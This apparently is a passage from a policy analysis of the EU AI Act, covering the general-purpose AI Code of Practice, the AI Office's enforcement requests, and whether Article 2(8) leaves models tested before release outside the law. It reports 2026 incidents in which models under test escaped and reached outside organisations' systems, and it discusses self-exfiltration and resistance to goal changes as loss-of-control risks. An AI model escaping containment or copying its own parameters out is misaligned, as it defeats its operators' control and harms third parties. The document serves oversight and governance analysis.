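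The delay comes partly from the product-safety approach the Commission chose in 2021, which depends on technical standards that the standards bodies took longer than planned to write. For general-purpose models, the Act relied on a code of practice, which the AI Office and outside experts finished in less than a year. Uuk wrote that nearly a thousand stakeholders took part.

As a result, the developer of a model that might help someone grow a virus already has to assess that risk, while the Lyon firm does not yet have to check its tool for bias under Article 10. The Commission understood biased recruitment software well in 2021, but its rules on such software will now apply more than six and a half years after it proposed them. Discrimination and data-protection law still protect job applicants. But Article 25 is also postponed, so for now the Lyon firm can rely only on the information that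 Article 53 guarantees.

The wait could be longer for systems already on sale. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements until the design changes significantly. Updates are again a problem for the Lyon firm, because its supplier may replace the model inside the tool at any time, and it is unclear whether that would count as a change to the firm's design.

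### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act mentions biological weapons and loss of control only in recital 110. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third is only for providers of models with systemic risk, and it names four risks that they must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
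- loss of control
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation of people

The Commission presents these as legal duties for all providers of the most advanced models, whether or not they have signed the Code. Fortune (2026) quoted a Commission statement from the end of July that listed them as systemic risks under the new rules. A similar Commission list, reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), also included threats to fundamental rights.

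In April 2019 the HLEG cut its explanation of self-improving AI, leaving only the name in a footnote. Six years later, the largest AI companies were promising to test for self-improvement, which the Code includes among the possible causes of loss of control, along with resistance to changes in the model's goals.

A signatory whose model can guide a beginner through growing a virus must decide in advance how much help with biological weapons it would consider unacceptable, and write this into a safety framework. It then tests the model, works out how someone might misuse it, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. In most cases it must also let independent experts test the model. If the risk is too high, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. It must protect the model's parameters from theft and, when it releases the model, send the AI Office a report on it.

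The Code still applies after a model is released. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) lists commitments to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and introduce new safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The Code also covers some events that the Act's definition of a serious incident may miss. For example, if a model copies its own parameters to an outside computer, the company should make a first report to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

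Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Uuk puts the number of signatories at more than twenty. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both companies must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply with the parts of the Code they rejected.

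Signing the Code has limited legal effect. According to recital 41 of the amending law, a code of practice does not create a presumption that companies comply with the Act. Companies may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, and both the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, found this one adequate. The same law removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by a binding act. To fine a company that breaks a promise in the Code, the Commission would therefore have to show that the company also broke the Act.

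As a result, the law oddly has long, binding lists of requirements for software that ranks job applicants, while the detailed rules on catastrophic risk are in a voluntary code. A code is practical because nobody knows yet which tests for loss of control are reliable, and experts can revise it much faster than Parliament and the Council can amend a law. But companies can also withdraw from a code much more easily than they can avoid a legal requirement.

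### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order safeguards and remove a model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler and 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, independent outside testing and the monitoring of released models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The rule on training data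 is much easier to check, since anyone can see whether a company has published a summary.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, wrote that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can choose between a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, and a formal decision, which the company must obey. A false answer can lead to a fine in either case.

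Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking incidents, according to The Financial Express. In October, the cash.ch report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named both companies as recipients of requests for information. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October, described the matter as an investigation. According to a summary of that article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient.

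The requests have not led to any known penalty. The German technology site Hardwareluxx wrote in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the Commission had neither found a breach of the Act nor imposed a sanction. Mätzler's article of 2 December was still about the requests for information. The EU tested Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, after months of delay caused by US export controls, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. It is unclear whether this was a formal evaluation under Article 92 or a test by agreement.

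The AI Office is also small for this work. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for active enforcement, wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because nobody had seen a "warning shot".

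### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed that models under test had gained access to real organisations' computer systems. *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, published by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, also mentioned incidents at Meta and at independent testing organisations. These events resemble the hypothetical case of a model evading its operators before release, which the 2021 proposal did not cover.

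Article 2(8) of the final Act is now the main obstacle to covering AI that has not been released. It excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. In comments to Euronews quoted by Bot Mutiny, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service.

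Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, share his reading. According to The New Indian Express, they said that the rules do not apply to research, testing or development and therefore leave Europeans "unprotected". They were also complaining that the Commission had shelved separate rules on AI liability, so they had a political reason to stress the gap. Their reading is still awkward for the Commission, because Benifei was one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act.

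The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx noted. The exception is of little use for a model that attacked real companies, because it too depends on intended purpose. The Act defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Lawmakers were thinking of a company that tries out, say, a medical device on volunteers. A developer that believes its model is sealed off from the internet is not running that kind of test.

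The Act's text also gives good reasons to think that it covers a model's development. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that arise from development. Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computation threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. Recital 114 calls for model evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". These provisions would make little sense if the Act did not apply at all before a model's release.

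One way to reconcile the provisions is to apply the duties to companies that later sell the model. The Commission could then examine how such a company developed the model and penalise it for careless testing. This would not cover a company that trains a model, loses control of it and never sells it. Enforcement would also come too late to prevent the harm.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) also ends once a model is on the EU market, so it does not cover later tests of that model, even in a closed laboratory. The Commission therefore needs to establish whether each model was already on sale there at the time of the incident. The incidents that prompted the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce duties the companies already had. A company could therefore challenge a fine for what it did before that date.

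The Commission has described its powers in different ways. In September it told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". That duty, which follows the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, would cover a careless test even if nothing went wrong. In October an unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, similarly told AFP that the Commission could act from the testing phase onwards after a loss of control that affects the internal market.

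The September version is better for safety and has support in Article 55. Under the October version, the Commission would have to wait until a model had harmed somebody outside the laboratory, and the text offers little support for making such harm the trigger. The model rules depend on a company placing a model on the market, and an escaped model that attacks a website has not been sold to anyone. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why the public needs protection, but the EU has separate rules for laboratories that work with dangerous organisms, and those rules apply before anything escapes.

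The Commission's questions to companies are broader than the October statements suggest, and include one about prevention. On 9 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If companies answer truthfully, the AI Office will learn how they test unreleased models, even if it could not fine them for testing badly.

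The Act's reporting duties may be tested before its fines. In May 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with an outside software service. According to Soares, the Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted a report that the Act required. If this account is right, the Commission believes that an incident during testing can trigger a legal duty to report. OpenAI could dispute that by pointing to Article 2(8), or by arguing that the incident caused none of the kinds of harm in the Act's definition. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue that the Code, which it signed, did not call for a report.

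### Successful adaptation or a confused law?

Uuk sees the Act's history as a success because the EU's institutions repaired the original framework during negotiations. They added rules for models, and created a Code and an AI Office that can adjust to new technology without a new law. But he wrote in July that the effectiveness of these measures would depend on enforcement, and later, as quoted by Soares, that information requests "on their own are not enough".

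Critics disagree about what went wrong. Some object, as France, Germany and Italy did in November 2023, that rules on models contradict the principle of regulating uses. In *General purpose AI models and measures in support of innovation* (2024), the law firm CMS described the change of approach but complained mainly about the drafting. It noted that a model is general-purpose if it "displays generality", which explains very little, and that the definition could expand to cover far more models. It also called the definition of systemic risk "too broad and unsatisfactory".

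Mazzini would prefer to start with a few high-risk uses, which puts him closer to the three governments than to Uuk. But his complaint that the law is too broad covers much of the Commission's own list of uses as well as the rules on models.

A law can coherently regulate both models and their uses. The EU regulates chemicals both as substances and as ingredients in toys or cosmetics, and companies are able to follow both sets of rules. The Act has two classifications for a similar reason, since the model company can test for dangerous abilities and the Lyon firm can test for unfair rankings. The vague definitions are a more serious problem, but the computation threshold makes them workable for the largest models.

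Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation" built around placing things on the market and putting them into service, which makes it hard to say how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. He saw a similar problem in the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. A company whose model escaped could make that argument, and a court would then have to decide whether the company's precautions were good enough.

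The incidents of 2026 support Gori's criticism much more than the claim that the EU should have regulated only uses. Nobody had chosen to use those models against the organisations they reached, so a longer list of high-risk uses would not have helped. Uuk is right that the EU adapted its categories, since between 2021 and 2024 lawmakers gave up the idea that every risk comes from an intended purpose. But they did not fully change when the rules start to apply, because they kept the idea that the law begins when a company puts something on sale.

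Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the safety problems. This would be a sensible condition for testing a model that is good at hacking. But the Commission could impose it on a company that has not released the model only if the courts accepted the Commission's broader reading of Article 55, or if Parliament and the Council narrowed Article 2(8). The Commission seems unlikely to propose that amendment soon, because its spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.
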